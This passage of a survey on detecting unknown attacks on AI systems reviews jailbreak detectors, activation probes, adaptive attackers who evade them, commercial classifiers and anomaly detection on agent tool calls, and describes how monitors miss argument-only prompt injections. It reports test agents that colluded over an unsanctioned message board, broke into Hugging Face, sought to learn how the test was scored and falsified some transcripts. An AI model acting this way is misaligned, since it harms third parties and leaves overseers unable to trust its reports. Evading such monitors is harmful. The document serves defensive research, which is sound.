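| Weekly, on the detector's own labels | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Weekly, on human labels | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The detector's own labels were as good as human ones after a month of human labels, but much worse after a week, when the detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining less often also made the detector worse. With one week of human labels and retraining every two months, it did no better than one that was never retrained.

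To reduce computation, Piet and colleagues tried retraining the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about. At a false positive rate of 1%, this detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when retrained on all the prompts and 98.0% without retraining. They ran each experiment only once, apart from the main comparison, so differences of a fraction of a point may be due to chance.

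The 0.3% miss rate probably overstates how well the method catches new exploits. The 76 exploits from the voting website appear an average of about 40 times each, with different harmful requests. Once the detector has learned an exploit, later copies are easy to catch, so a miss rate over all prompts doesn't show how often it misses the first few. The study also leaves out jailbreaks spread over several messages and attackers who know about the detector. Such an attacker might change an exploit slowly so that retraining teaches the detector to label it harmless, a risk similar to one NIST warned about for anomaly detectors in 2007.

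### Testing what a prompt unlocks

Exploits can differ completely in wording, but a universal jailbreak has to make the model answer many kinds of harmful request. Piet and colleagues check for this directly with a method they call active monitoring:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's response to a prompt. If the response seems harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the exploit from the harmful request and replaces the request with a blank.
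3. The system fills the blank with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and gives the results to a test model.
4. It raises an alarm if the test model's responses contain at least five kinds of harm.

The method counts kinds of harm because a harmful response doesn't always mean the template is a universal jailbreak. A long story written to produce one violent scene may produce that scene whatever request is inserted, so the story scores only one. A template that the test model refuses scores zero.

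Active monitoring needs no labelled jailbreaks and no training. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreaks, including failed attempts, which are less harmful to miss. At the same false positive rate, the self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks, and PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1%.

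It did much better than the self-trained detector on two automated attacks that were missing from the data. GCG and AutoDAN use a program to search for text that makes a model comply, and GCG's results often look like nonsense. These are the shares caught among prompts that produced a harmful response:

| Attack | Self-trained detector | Active monitoring |
|---|---:|---:|
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |
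| GCG | 14% | 79% |

The test used 2,800 prompts but only 56 different exploits, so the percentages are less certain than they seem. Most of the remaining misses happened because the language model couldn't separate a partly nonsensical exploit from the request.

Active monitoring can't block the first use of a jailbreak, because a harmful response has to trigger it. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single purpose, exploits that don't work on the test model, and harmful responses that the moderation tool fails to flag. Harmless prompts sometimes cause false alarms, for example because they contain words like "wound" or "abuse".

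Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to find new exploits that analysts can add to the main detector's training data. Among the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful response, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. However, the detector's miss rate of 0.2% comes to about eight jailbreaks in the whole dataset, so this result is based on very few prompts.

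### Noticing a new source of attacks

A series of prompts may show that an attack is new even when no single prompt does. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, developed Persist-3, which checks whether recent attack prompts come from a known source. A source here means one attack method used against one model. Persist-3 processes each prompt as follows:

1. It takes the target model's activations for the prompt and compresses them to at most 32 numbers.
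2. For each known source, it measures the Mahalanobis distance from that source's average. It converts the distance to a conformal p-value, which is low if the prompt is farther away than most known prompts from that source.
3. It takes −log p, which is high for an unusual prompt, and averages it over the last ten prompts. This gives one average per known source.
4. It keeps the smallest average, which belongs to the known source that fits best.
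5. It raises an alarm if this minimum is at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

If a prompt really comes from a known source, its −log p for that source is about 1 on average. In the main test the threshold was about 2.56, which ten prompts would reach if each had a p-value of about 0.08. Here is an invented example with two known sources, A and B:

| Last ten prompts | Average for A | Average for B | Minimum | At or above 2.56? |
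|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | no |
| All from a very different new source | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | yes |
| All from a new source similar to A | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 | no |
| Five from A, then five from B | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 | yes |

Taking the minimum prevents a false alarm when prompts from A look nothing like those from B. The last row shows that the detector can still raise a false alarm after an attacker switches between two known sources, because neither source accounts for all ten prompts. Requiring three consecutive high values removes many brief false alarms.

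Qian and colleagues tested the detection of new jailbreaks with eleven attack methods and four small language models, leaving out one source at a time. Each test series had 500 prompts from a known source followed by 500 from the unseen one. Persist-3 detected the unseen source in 45.8% of cases, and a cumulative method detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series that came from one known source throughout. The detection rates are quite uncertain because the study used only eleven attack methods. The 95% intervals are 34–63% for Persist-3 and 49–79% for the cumulative method.

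The cumulative method keeps a running score R and updates it after every prompt:

R ← (1 + R)(1 + λ(1 − 2p))

Here p is the highest p-value among the known sources, after a correction for limited data, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose every prompt has a p of 0.3. Persist-3's average stays at 1.2, so it never raises an alarm, but with λ set to 1, the running score passes 68.7, the threshold used in the main test, within ten prompts. The drawback of the running score is that old prompts keep affecting it after an attacker switches, whereas Persist-3 depends only on the latest twelve prompts.

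Unseen sources were harder to detect when they were close to a known source. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between distance from a known source and detection rate was 0.98. Other defences may not make up for these misses, because they can also miss the known sources that the unseen ones resemble. When Qian and colleagues ran two existing jailbreak detectors on series from known sources, the detectors flagged only 62% and 31% of the prompts.

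### When prompts don't come from one source

The mathematical guarantees for Persist-3 assume that at least twelve prompts in a row come from the same source. Qian and colleagues also tested attackers who switch sources faster. Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the unseen stretches when unseen and known sources alternated every twelve prompts, and in 8% when they alternated every three.

Persist-3 still raised at least one alarm during an unseen stretch in 61% of series. But in another test, it also raised alarms in 61% of series that switched among known sources every five prompts and included no new source. An alarm during fast switching is therefore weak evidence of a new source.

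The test series also contain only attack prompts, which is a bigger problem for real use. A company that runs a chatbot receives mostly harmless prompts, from many people at once. Harmless prompts probably don't resemble any known attack source, so they could trigger Persist-3 too. The company would first have to pick out the attack prompts and group them by account or campaign. If the detector that picks them out misses a new attack, Persist-3 never receives it.

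Persist-3 added some protection in a replay of attacks on Llama 2, an older language model. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the series for stricter review. This raised the share of successful jailbreaks stopped from 30.4% to 37.4% for Prompt Guard 2, a later version of Meta's detector, and from 39.7% to 47.1% for another detector. Qian and colleagues assume that the review stops every attack it receives, so the true gain could be smaller.

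### Detectors that read activations

The other detector in that replay was Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It was built without training on any jailbreaks, so every jailbreak counts as an unknown attack. Its reference set contains 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful ones.

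A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each with its own activations. At every layer, the detector ranks the 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then averages the ranks of the ten closest harmless prompts. If these are also the ten closest prompts overall, the average is 5.5. A harmless prompt might have averages of 6, 7 and 6 at three successive layers, while a jailbreak might have 40, 300 and 15. The jailbreak's activations resemble those of harmful prompts in the middle layers, then become more like those of harmless prompts in the later layers, before the model answers. An isolation forest trained on the averages for harmless prompts flags unusual patterns.

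The detector averaged an AUROC of 0.94 across ten attacks and four models, with individual combinations ranging from 0.835 to 0.990. When Zhang and colleagues varied the sources of the reference prompts, the average was 0.88. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. It also flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake, though the reference set included similar prompts from the same collection, which probably helped.

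A false positive rate of 5% would still mean 50,000 false alarms for every million harmless prompts. In the replay by Qian and colleagues, the detector stopped only 39.7% of successful jailbreaks when it worked alone. That test used a different mix of attacks and perhaps a different threshold, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that a jailbreak detector can miss many attacks despite a high AUROC, as happened with network traffic.

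Another detector that needs no training measures how uncertain the model is about the next token at each layer, and whether this uncertainty rises or falls steadily. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.941 for this method on Llama 3.1 8B. However, its harmful test prompts come from collections of harmful requests, so the score may reflect the method's ability to recognise dangerous subjects more than its ability to recognise new exploits. Harmful prompts also made the uncertainty fall in two model families and rise in a third, so a defender would need some harmful examples to find out which applies.

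Detectors that use a model's activations can easily learn to recognise something other than harmfulness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe on an early layer and found that it distinguished two collections of harmless prompts (AUROC 0.866) better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643), because it had mostly learned to recognise topics. Mistakes like this can cause many errors on new data. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested detectors on datasets they had not been trained on. One had an average false positive rate of 47% and missed 17% of jailbreaks, while another had an average false positive rate of 33% and missed 26%.

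*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends checks that would expose such problems. Researchers should test a probe on exploit templates it hasn't trained on, and find out whether it stops everything that shares a template's surface features. They should also measure detection only on attacks that produced something harmful, since a failed attack can otherwise look like a success for the detector.

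Activations can also help stop a jailbreak directly. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, skipped the layers whose activations looked most like those of known jailbreaks. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved the model's normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Disrupting the other 6% would be unacceptable for most services. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, so the model's own refusals can't explain the blocked attempts.

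### Attackers who know the detector

Adaptive attackers defeat many of these detectors. Zhang and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full access to the model and the detector and let it search for prompts that both jailbreak the model and look harmless. Four earlier detectors that use a model's internal signals caught between 0% and 28% of these attacks on Llama 2, and none on another model, Vicuna.

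A probe tested in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attacker. Even the highest score among the 300 was well below the alarm threshold, so lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't have helped.

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics did much better, catching 76% of adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. Its ranks change in jumps, which makes it hard to calculate which small changes to a prompt would help an attack evade detection. The simulated attacker therefore had to rely on approximations, and another attacker may find better ones. Carlini and Wagner defeated detectors of altered images that had also done well in their creators' tests.

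On Llama 2, 17% of the adaptive prompts both worked and escaped detection. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting through within four tries. Unlike this attacker, customers of a commercial service can't inspect the model or the detector, but they can keep trying unless the company notices the failed attempts and closes their accounts.

### Classifiers in commercial services

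AI developers run jailbreak detectors on their own services. Anthropic's detectors, which it calls classifiers, run alongside its Claude models, check for signs of misuse such as jailbreaks, and can stop Claude from answering.

Checking every message with a large classifier would take a lot of compute, so Anthropic uses two stages. A probe that needs little compute first checks Claude's activations on all traffic. If an exchange looks suspicious, a stronger classifier examines both the user's messages and Claude's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on this design, explains that seeing both helps the classifier catch disguised answers, which may look harmless on their own. It also quotes OpenAI on a similar filter, whose first tier only determines whether the content is related to biology.

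The two-stage design lets the probe flag more harmless exchanges, because the stronger classifier can clear them. But a jailbreak that the probe misses never reaches the stronger classifier. Anthropic says that attacks succeeded less often against this system than against any other approach it had tested, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests on a few sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's tests had found no universal jailbreak, but that the company did not say whether they had found partial ones. A jailbreak technique then prompted US export controls. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases".

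So Anthropic responded quickly once it knew about the jailbreak, but the 99% figure applies only to that technique and gives little information about the next one. It is closer to the detection rate of an updated signature than to a result on an unknown attack.

Catching more attacks also means blocking more harmless requests. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks, and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests. They cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

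In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's results as a measure of how much safeguards can lower a model's performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to paddo, the cybersecurity safeguards caused the loss even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the weaker model that takes over flagged requests. Switching models therefore doesn't always prevent a harmful answer, but it does mean that a less capable model gives it.

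For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also added training to refuse harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human testers, while refusing fewer harmless ones. These results cover the model's own answers, so they don't show how well a separate detector would catch a jailbreak that got past the model's training.

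None of these developer reports includes a miss rate for new jailbreaks. When skilled testers try hard and fail to find a universal jailbreak, that is meaningful evidence, and better than a high score on a fixed set of old attacks. But its strength depends on how long they searched, and it doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work for only one kind of request.

Both companies also restrict who can use their models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI planned to give advanced cybersecurity features to a group of testers first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the latest versions, from November, again share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. This lets Anthropic set strict classifiers for the public without blocking approved researchers.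 However, because the underlying model is the same, a jailbreak that gets past all of Fable's safeguards could give anyone the abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations.

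## Can AI agents be monitored like computers on a network?

Defenders can monitor AI agents much as they monitor computers, because an agent's tool calls leave a log that shows many attacks. But some attacks change only what the agent sends to a tool, such as the address for an email. In one test, a detector that examined the content of calls still missed nearly two thirds of these attacks.

### Short sequences of system calls

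Early anomaly detectors profiled users, whose habits vary a lot. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) profiled programs instead, using their system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. A program's code rarely changes, so its calls tend to follow each other in the same short patterns, even if no two complete runs are alike. The idea came from the immune system, which can react to foreign cells it has not encountered before.

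The detector stores which calls follow each call within a short distance. In an example from the paper, a normal run consists of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. With a lookahead of three, the detector stores that "open" can have "read" one place later, "mmap" two places later, and so on. A run of L calls with a lookahead of k contains

k(L − (k + 1)/2)

such pairs, which comes to 18 here. If "open" replaces the second "mmap" in a new run, four of the 18 pairs are missing from the stored profile, so the mismatch rate is 22%.

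Forrest and colleagues built a profile of sendmail, a program that delivers email, from 112 test messages that covered as many normal uses as possible. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different pairs of calls, so the program's normal behaviour was very regular.

Every attack they tried on sendmail produced mismatches, at rates from 0.3% to 4.2%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding the same mail to each other, produced a rate of 1.8%. A threshold high enough to ignore this fault would have missed some of the attacks. They did not choose a threshold or measure false alarms on a mail server in daily use.

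The profile leaves out timing and the values passed with each call, such as the name of the file to open. Its designers therefore expected it to miss an intruder who uses someone else's account, and any attack in which the program makes only its normal calls.

### The same method on an agent's tool calls

An AI agent's tool calls resemble a program's system calls, since the agent needs them to affect anything outside the conversation. Attackers can influence these calls by putting instructions in the data the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. The language model receives the user's request and the documents it opens as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in a document as if it came from the user.

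Take an invented office agent that answers requests for documents. In a normal session it calls read_email, search_files, read_file and send_email, in that order. With a lookahead of two, this sequence contains five pairs. A detector that has stored them would score three new sessions like this:

| New session | Calls | Pairs not in the profile |
|---|---|---:|
| Agent uploads the file to an attacker's website | read_email, search_files, read_file, upload_file | 2 of 5 |
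| Agent finds no file and replies to say so | read_email, search_files, send_email | 2 of 3 |
| Agent emails the file to an attacker | read_email, search_files, read_file, send_email | 0 of 5 |

The detector flags the upload without having been given a description of the attack. It also flags the harmless reply, but training on more sessions would prevent that false alarm. It misses the file emailed to an attacker, and more training would not help, because only the recipient's address differs from a normal session. A rule that limits whom the agent may email could stop that attack.

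Agents are probably also harder to profile than sendmail. A language model chooses its next tool based on each request, so its harmless sequences vary more than those of a program with fixed code.

### Looking inside the calls

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much checking the contents of tool calls helps detect attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Most of the evidence comes from RAS-Eval, a public collection of 80 tasks such as managing files or a calendar, which supplied 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In 82% of the attacks, the attacker changed both the arguments (what the agent sends to a tool) and the tool's responses. The remaining attacks changed only one.

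One version of the detector used only metadata: the tool names, the length of each response, and a number computed from the arguments but unrelated to their meaning. Another version used the content, with a small language model converting each argument text and each response into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists.

Both versions used a neural network that treats a session as a graph. Links join consecutive calls, and also join two calls when text from the response to one reappears in the arguments of the other. These are the AUROCs for two ways of splitting the data:

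| Information used | No task in both training and test data | Same tasks allowed in both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The right-hand split can make metadata look nearly sufficient because a detector can learn to recognise each task by the tools it needs and repeat the label that task usually had in training. Repeated flows inflate the scores of network detectors in a similar way. The figure of 0.640 is uncertain because each test covered only about 16 tasks and the results varied widely between runs.

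The links between calls added little. A simple neural network without them had an AUROC of 0.896, and XGBoost, which also ignored them, reached 0.975. That high score still came with many false alarms. The table below includes results from ATBench, a second collection with shorter sessions and subtler attacks:

| Detector and data | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| XGBoost, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% |
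| Random forest, RAS-Eval | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| Best graph network, RAS-Eval | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| XGBoost, ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Random forest, ATBench | 61.3% | 21.1% |

If one session in a thousand were an attack, only about 1.3% of alarms would be true, based on XGBoost's results on RAS-Eval. Zavrak did not tune the detectors for a low false positive rate, so a stricter threshold might give a better balance between false alarms and missed attacks. The detectors also judge a session only after it has ended, so they can help an investigation but can't stop an email the agent has already sent.

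Zavrak also combined the two collections and added harmless sessions from a third. XGBoost then caught 94.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 8.6%. However, the third collection contained no attacks and came from a different agent system, so a detector could label its sessions harmless just by recognising their source.

The attack in the office example, which changes only an argument, remained hard to detect even with content. In one run, the best graph network caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, 81.8% of those that changed only responses, and 36.8% (21 of 57) of those that changed only arguments. Replacing one file path with another barely changes the meaning of the text, and harmless sessions also contain many different file paths.

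### Did the detector learn to recognise attacks?

None of these tests held out a type of attack, so the results measure how well a detector recognises a known kind of attack in an unfamiliar task. In network traffic, detectors that caught nearly all known attacks missed most attacks from some new families, and this study provides no evidence that agent detectors would avoid the same drop in detection.

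Another problem is that the harmless sessions in the RAS-Eval data came from eight language models, while every attacked session came from one of them, glm-4-flash. A detector could score well by recognising how that model writes. Zavrak checked whether metadata could identify the harmless sessions that came from glm-4-flash, and it couldn't (AUROC 0.41). But the check did not cover content, where a model's writing style would show, so part of the advantage of content over metadata could come from recognising the model.

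The style of glm-4-flash probably isn't the whole explanation. The attacks that changed only arguments also ran on that model, so a detector relying mainly on style should have caught most of them too. It caught only 36.8%, though that is well above its false positive rate, so style may have contributed. Running the attacks on several models would settle the question.

Zavrak also tried to reduce the need for labelled attacks by training a network on harmless sessions before training it on labelled ones. This would be useful against new attacks, which have no labels yet. However, with a tenth of the labels, the network had an AUROC of 0.69 with the extra training and 0.80 without it. With all the labels, the two scores were practically equal. The experiment did not include a detector trained only on harmless sessions, so it does not show how well a detector could recognise attacks by learning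 only an agent's normal behaviour.

### Templates and trained checkers

Other detectors for agents need different information, which affects who can use them. Zavrak describes TraceAegis, which learns templates of how calls and data should connect in a particular kind of job, then checks new sessions against them. It reports an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for every kind of job. Like written specifications, these templates suit an agent that processes invoices better than a general assistant.

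MindGuard, another system in Zavrak's comparison, measures how strongly a model's decision to call a tool depends on each part of its input. It targets tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool the agent uses. Its average precision, which averages the share of alarms that are true across different thresholds, is between 94% and 99%. But it needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

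False alarms can be far more common than in Zavrak's tests. One earlier system, trained on about 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity, raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data. At that rate, an alarm gives an analyst almost no information about whether a session is an attack.

A language model can also learn to check an agent's work. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small model on about 57,000 records of agents solving problems. About half were sound, and they created the rest by altering one step of a sound record and having a language model continue from there. The trained model checks a task every few steps, and if it finds an error, the agent can go back to the step before the error. The trained model outperformed general-purpose models that had only been given instructions.

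TrajAD covers three kinds of error: failing at the task, wasting steps, and continuing when the task is finished or impossible. The training and test data contain the same tasks and the same three kinds of error. The errors are accidents rather than attacks. An agent that efficiently follows an attacker's hidden instructions might make none of them, so a checker of this kind might not flag it.

Research on attacks that work through an agent's actions is scarce. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Only four (4.7%) dealt with weaknesses such as tool misuse, while 66% dealt with inputs such as jailbreaks. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by almost four to one.

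### Google's two-stage detector

Commercial products have appeared despite the limited research. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Agent Anomaly Detection, which Google made available to selected customers in September. A statistical check that takes little compute covers all sessions and picks out unusual ones. A language model then examines those in detail, and an analyst receives a severity rating and an explanation.

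In one example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent repeats the call until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Each call is permitted and none causes an error, but the pattern is unusual. The detector can find such a pattern without being given a description of it beforehand. The pattern may not be an attack, since the user may need the whole catalogue.

The two stages save computation, but the language model never examines a session that passes the statistical check. An attack that changes one email address might therefore go unnoticed. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the language model, as in Canale's tests, because an agent's log can contain the text used to mislead the agent.

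According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the analysis runs asynchronously so that it doesn't slow the agent down, but a harmful action may be complete before anyone receives an alarm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that the anomaly detector works alongside another that looks for known malicious activity, such as connections to known bad addresses. Google has combined anomaly and signature detection, as most network products do.

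### When agents are the intruders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the test was scored.

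Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The agents begin using the main message board |
| 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it detected an intrusion earlier in the week |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals unexpected behaviour by its agents |
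| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that connects its agents to the intrusion |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sort the signals from the company's security tools, and that a correlation between several signals exposed the attack. The 16th was a Thursday, so the company's staff probably learned of the intrusion two to four days after it began.

The software may have detected the attack before the staff did. According to the security company Anzenna, Hugging Face's system had combined several ambiguous signals into one clear sign of an attack, but it did not raise the alert's priority or call anyone on duty. A better detector would not have fixed this part of the delay. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

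Eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and 11 days after the agents started using the message board, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests related to accounts and permissions on OpenAI's own research systems. This alert started OpenAI's response. The requests came from later activity by agents, not from the attack, and at first nobody at OpenAI connected the two. The next day, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its systems.

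METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A detector that relies on transcripts could miss actions they misreport. The "clandestine user" in James P. Anderson Co.'s 1980 report posed much the same problem. Zavrak's detector is meant to run at the gateway between an agent and its tools, where the record would probably be harder for the agent to alter.

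After the alarm, Hugging Face used language models again to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers instead. Safeguards against misuse can therefore delay people trying to stop an attack.

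### Was the alarm for something new?

The alarms seem to have responded mostly to familiar signs of a break-in. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the techniques "mundane" and says the new element was an agent combining them without supervision. OpenAI's alert concerned misuse of accounts and permissions, which defenders have looked for since the first intrusion detectors.

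Elastic also considers the attack's path familiar and says that its existing rules cover such behaviour. But it matched the rules to the attack afterwards, when the details were public, which is weaker evidence than a test in which the rules had to detect the attack. Elastic also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells security software.

The agents exploited some software flaws that were unknown at the time. But what an intruder does after getting in can be familiar, as *Zero Day Attacks* found in 20 years of incidents. A detector with rules for those later steps would not have been dealing with an unknown attack, even though this kind of intruder was new. Hugging Face noted that the industry had been forecasting attacks by autonomous agents, so the attack was not an unknown unknown for the company either.

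This was also an attack that somebody detected. Unnoticed intrusions don't lead to public reports, so this case can't show how often monitoring catches an agent.

The scale and organisation of the attack were less familiar. Hugging Face describes many thousands of actions across a large number of temporary computing environments. Traces like these may make attacks run by AI recognisable. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked attackers' campaigns with autonomous agents and found that the agents used standard tools but left distinct traces.

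However, detecting an AI agent does not prove that an attack is happening, because a company that uses agents for its own work will have harmless activity that is just as fast and widely spread. An attacker can also tell an agent to work slowly, which would remove one of the clearest differences between an agent and a human intruder.

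## What research would make detection of unknown attacks more reliable?

Fairer tests would show which detectors to trust. Other research could help defenders notice an attack by the damage it does, learn about it from earlier victims, and write a rule against it sooner. None of this would guarantee catching the first attack of a new kind, so some researchers would rather limit what any attack can achieve.

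### What the research agendas prioritise

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues treat detecting new kinds of misuse as a central problem. They argue that people who misuse AI systems have a reason to try new methods, because defenders recognise familiar ones more easily. They see the main obstacle as neural networks learning representations that work poorly for detecting anomalies unlike any in training. At the time, detectors for large images couldn't even reliably flag random noise.

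Some researchers call for work on attacks whose form the defender doesn't know beforehand, and for detectors that explain where an anomaly came from and whether it matters. They also suggest using machine learning to predict the next phase of a cyberattack, and judging those predictions by how early they come as well as how often they are right.

Two years later, a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, was less hopeful about unknown attacks. Nine participants rated 18 problems in network defence, and Dietrich, Kargl and colleagues, in *Network Attack Detection and Defense*, report the ratings. These are some of them:

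| Problem | Importance | Potential of AI | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unknown attacks | High | Low | High |
| Detecting variants of known attacks | Medium | High | Low to medium |
| Describing alarms for analysts | High | High | Low |
| Prioritising and combining alarms | High | High | Medium to high |
| Writing rules from traces of past attacks | Medium to high | Medium | Low |
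| Merging traces shared by different teams | Medium | Medium to high | Low |

The group explained the first row by saying that a model cannot rely on the past to recognise new threats. Nine people's opinions are weak evidence, and the group planned to survey more practitioners. But the ratings fit Zaro's results for known and new attack families.

Government work in 2026 has concentrated on controlling and monitoring AI agents. In January, NIST (2026) asked companies and researchers how to "constrain and monitor" an agent's access to other systems. It received more than 80 substantive replies, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats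 and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

The US National Academies held a two-day meeting on research priorities in April. The programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), includes sessions on evaluation, controlling agents and adapting established security principles, but none specifically on detection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives monitoring more attention. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* calls for systems that catch harm cheaply, especially harm caused by agents, and for realistic tests that also measure costs and inconvenience to users. An AISI job advertisement lists a related project, a benchmark for detecting misuse and jailbreak development across many interactions.

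The 2021 agenda therefore relies more on better anomaly detectors than the later agendas, which focus more on helping analysts, sharing information and restricting access. These measures don't require a detector to recognise every new attack.

### Fairer tests

A fair test would hold out whole attack families from training and evaluate the detector on new tasks and on data collected later than the training data. Researchers would fix the false positive rate before looking at the results and include attackers who know how the detector works. Existing studies have each done part of this. Zaro held out attack families at a false positive rate of 1%, Zavrak kept the training and test tasks separate, and Piet and colleagues tracked jailbreaks over time.

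Such tests also need more attack families. Suppose a detector reliably catches all six held-out families. If those families were a random sample of future ones, the detector might still catch only 61% of future families, because a detector with that rate would pass all six tests 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90% would take 29 families without a miss. Testing thousands of extra flows from the same six families wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. False alarms are easier to measure, because about 30,000 independent harmless events without an alarm would show that the false positive rate is probably below 0.01%.

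Attackers don't choose families at random, so even 29 successes would not prove that a detector is reliable against unknown attacks. In a harder test, researchers would finalize the detector and then pay a separate team to invent attacks against it. This is probably the closest a test can come to unknown unknowns, since the detector's designers wouldn't know what the team would try. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a contest of this kind for backdoors, in which some researchers act as attackers and others as auditors.

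Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran a similar exercise in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor is meant to detect attackers who split a harmful task among several accounts so that each conversation seems innocent. Over two months, six people with full access to the monitor made more than 100,000 attempts to attack successive versions of it. They found that rewording could scatter related requests and delay their review, and that ambiguous cases stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The designers changed the monitor in response.

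The monitor also unexpectedly helped to catch repeated jailbreak attempts during the exercise, which it wasn't designed to do, because the attackers reused variants of a jailbreak across accounts. Having a new team attack the final version would better measure how well the monitor handles unfamiliar attacks, since the designers had already learned from the first team.

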